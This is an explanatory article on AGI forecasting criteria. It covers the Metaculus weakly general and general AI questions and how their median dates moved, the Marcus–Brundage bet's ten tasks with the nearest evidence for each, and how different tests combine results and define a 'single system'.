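The easier question opened on Metaculus in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A system that met its conditions would count as AGI, although its text described them as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another test on the site. Metaculus later changed the name to "weakly general AI", so old articles that give Metaculus's date for AGI may refer to this question. The original also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that the site has since dropped.

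The harder question, on the first "general AI system", opened in August 2020. Manifold copied it for its own market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, including the two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects notes on AI, the other requirements are robotics, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and APPS (programming problems). Hendrycks was the lead author of both datasets.

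| Question | Condition | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal | Probably met in substance by models that passed tests of 5 and 15 minutes, but the contest has not run since 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd puzzles, which ask what a word such as "it" refers to | Probably met, though GPT-4's 87.5% in 2023 fell just short and developers rarely publish the score now |
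| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Looks met, since OpenAI reported the 89th percentile for GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, from the screen and normal controls | No demonstration by a general model seems to exist, and the narrow programs that managed it needed far more play |
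| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No published test of this length |
| General | Assemble a large model kit of a Ferrari racing car from human-readable instructions | No demonstration, and robots still struggle with flat-pack furniture |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | Leading models have passed the average, but the minimum for every subject is harder to confirm |
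| General | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt | Unclear, because developers seldom report it |

The descriptions make the conditions sound easier than they are. Metaculus called the 2020 list "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", but by definition only a quarter of test-takers reach the 75th percentile in mathematics, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is a difficult game. The harder list requires only that "at least some humans" can meet each condition.

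Nobody has credited one system with all four conditions on either list, mainly because of the rule that a single system must meet them all. For the easier question, the system must explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress in words while it plays, so a developer can't connect a game-playing program to a chatbot and call them one machine. The models that do well in Turing tests and exams don't control robot hands that could build a model car.

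Some of the evidence is missing only because nobody has done the work. Developers lose interest in an old benchmark once their models do well on it, and few would spend money testing a model on a 1984 Atari game to settle a forecasting question. For the easier question, a "confident credible statement" from a developer would be enough without a public demonstration, but no company appears to have made one that covers all four conditions.

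The harder question is less strict about repetition and requires only one successful demonstration each for the Turing test and the car. As with the coffee test, one success is weak evidence of reliability, so a robot could meet the condition and then fail to build the next kit.

Some forecasters doubt that the harder list is demanding enough. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. The market's creator worries that a rigid model, unable to acquire any truly new ability, could meet all the conditions. That argument is more useful than the percentage, because only seven people had traded and the creator will settle the market by their own feeling about the winning system.

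### Why the forecasts moved later

In July 2023 The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for the easier question, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. The median is the date by which the forecasters as a group give a system an even chance of having met the conditions. The median has since moved later.

| When the forecast was made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
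|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Question not yet open |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The figures for 2025 come from the Metaculus pages for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The March figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had made forecasts on the easier question and about 1,900 on the harder one.

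Metaculus's forecast ranges in June 2026 were wide, running from November 2026 to March 2032 for weakly general AI and from March 2029 to June 2041 for general AI. These ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecast, which leaves a quarter of the probability after the later date. Manifold's copy of the general AI question gave a mean date of 2036, but only 23 people had traded on it, and guesses about the distant future affect a mean more than a median.

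In July 2023 forecasters thought weakly general AI was about 30 months away. Three years later they thought it was 25 months away, although models had improved greatly. Forecasters may have learned that the remaining conditions were harder than they looked. They may also have noticed that someone has to run the tests, and that there was little urgency to do so. The date depends on when a system is "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a system that could already meet the conditions would not count until someone tested it and announced the result. The later forecast date is therefore poor evidence that progress in AI has slowed.

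### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, agreed on ten tasks for AI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charity.

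The tasks come from lists that Marcus published in 2023 and 2024. Marcus and Brundage dropped physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts to manage the next two. The last four are at the limits of what the most capable people can do.

| Task | Nearest evidence so far | What the evidence leaves open |
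|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | GPT-5 got 1 of 4 points for visual working memory, which includes questions about long films | How newer models do, and whether they know when to laugh |
| 2. Answer searching questions about a new novel | GPT-5 got full marks for reading | Whether it understands what a novel only implies |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | GPT-5 got 0 of 4 points for avoiding invented facts | The test banned search, which the bet doesn't |
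| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard set-up | The benchmark's games are puzzles made for testing, not commercial games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Nearly every model scored 0% on the legal tasks of GDPx | Those tasks were not briefs |
| 6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | METR's long time horizons in software | Its tasks don't require bug-free programs of that size |
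| 7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | None found | Who would judge |
| 8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | None found | Who would judge |
| 9. Make a Nobel-level discovery that changes a field | OpenAI's announcement on the Navier–Stokes problem | People had posed that problem, and the task asks for a shift in how scientists think |
| 10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The best system scored 17.07% on ArXivLean, a test of formal proofs, in April 2026 | The test sets a different task, and newer systems may do much better |

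Progress is clearest on the fourth task. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models earlier in 2026, before Astra. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat because it squares the ratio of human steps to model steps. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that a model which needs 100 steps where a person needs 10 gets only 1%. People solved every game at the first attempt. No plausible correction for the scoring would turn 0.43% into 62.7%, so models have become far better at learning unfamiliar games.

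Brundage has less room for failure than the pass mark suggests. He needs AI to succeed at one or more of books, screenplays and scientific discovery, because the other seven tasks aren't enough for him to win. He also needs it to succeed at nearly everything else. A reader commented under the bet that success at any of these three would show substantially more ability than AGI needs, since few people could do it.

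At ten to one, the odds are fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning. Even if AI were certain to do the other seven tasks, and the three hardest were independent of each other, each of those three would need about a 55% chance of success to give him those odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Metaculus forecasters also put the chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030 at 96%. They expected plenty of progress but doubted that AI would do eight tasks in three years.

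A jointly chosen panel of judges will have wide discretion and may take months to decide. The judges ask whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. That is fair to Brundage, because companies have little reason to write an Oscar-level screenplay just to prove a point. But attempting all ten tasks could cost $10 million in computing alone, 500 times the larger stake. The judges will probably have to rely on published work, and on their own opinion where there is none.

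Mathematicians pushed for clearer terms on the tenth task. Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure, and he and Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, agreed on a softer version. The program must convert all 20 papers it is given, which come from different areas and build on results that existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics contain. Requiring all 20 makes the task harder than it sounds, because a system that can convert 95% of such papers would convert all 20 only 36% of the time, and one that can convert 99% would do so 82% of the time.

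### One failure under three sets of rules

A machine that does everything on a list perfectly except for one item, which it fails completely, would get different verdicts from these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90% and say that it isn't AGI. On Metaculus it would fail, with no credit for the conditions it met. Marcus and Brundage would count nine tasks out of ten and call the result strong evidence of general intelligence. The verdicts depend on how each test combines its results, so anyone who announces that a machine has passed should state that rule as well as the list.

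If a test requires every item, one badly chosen item can block a verdict for years, as *Montezuma's Revenge* may be doing now. A pass mark of eight out of ten avoids this but lets a machine pass without an essential ability. If Marcus and Brundage had included lasting memory among their ten tasks, a machine without it could still have won Brundage the bet.

Lists that name exact tests are easier to judge but go out of date sooner. Two judges could hardly disagree about whether a system scored 90% on MMLU, but developers have moved on to harder exams. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by describing tasks and letting graders use the best tests available at the time, but graders may disagree. Marcus and Brundage's term "Pulitzer-caliber" will still apply in 2027, but the judges will have to decide what qualifies.

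All of these tests require a single system, but none defines "single system" well enough. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, so it is unclear whether two systems that do five tasks each would count. Metaculus requires a system that can explain what it is doing, but a language model could do the explaining for a separate robot program. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which software chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. The 57% they reported may therefore be the combined score of two models.
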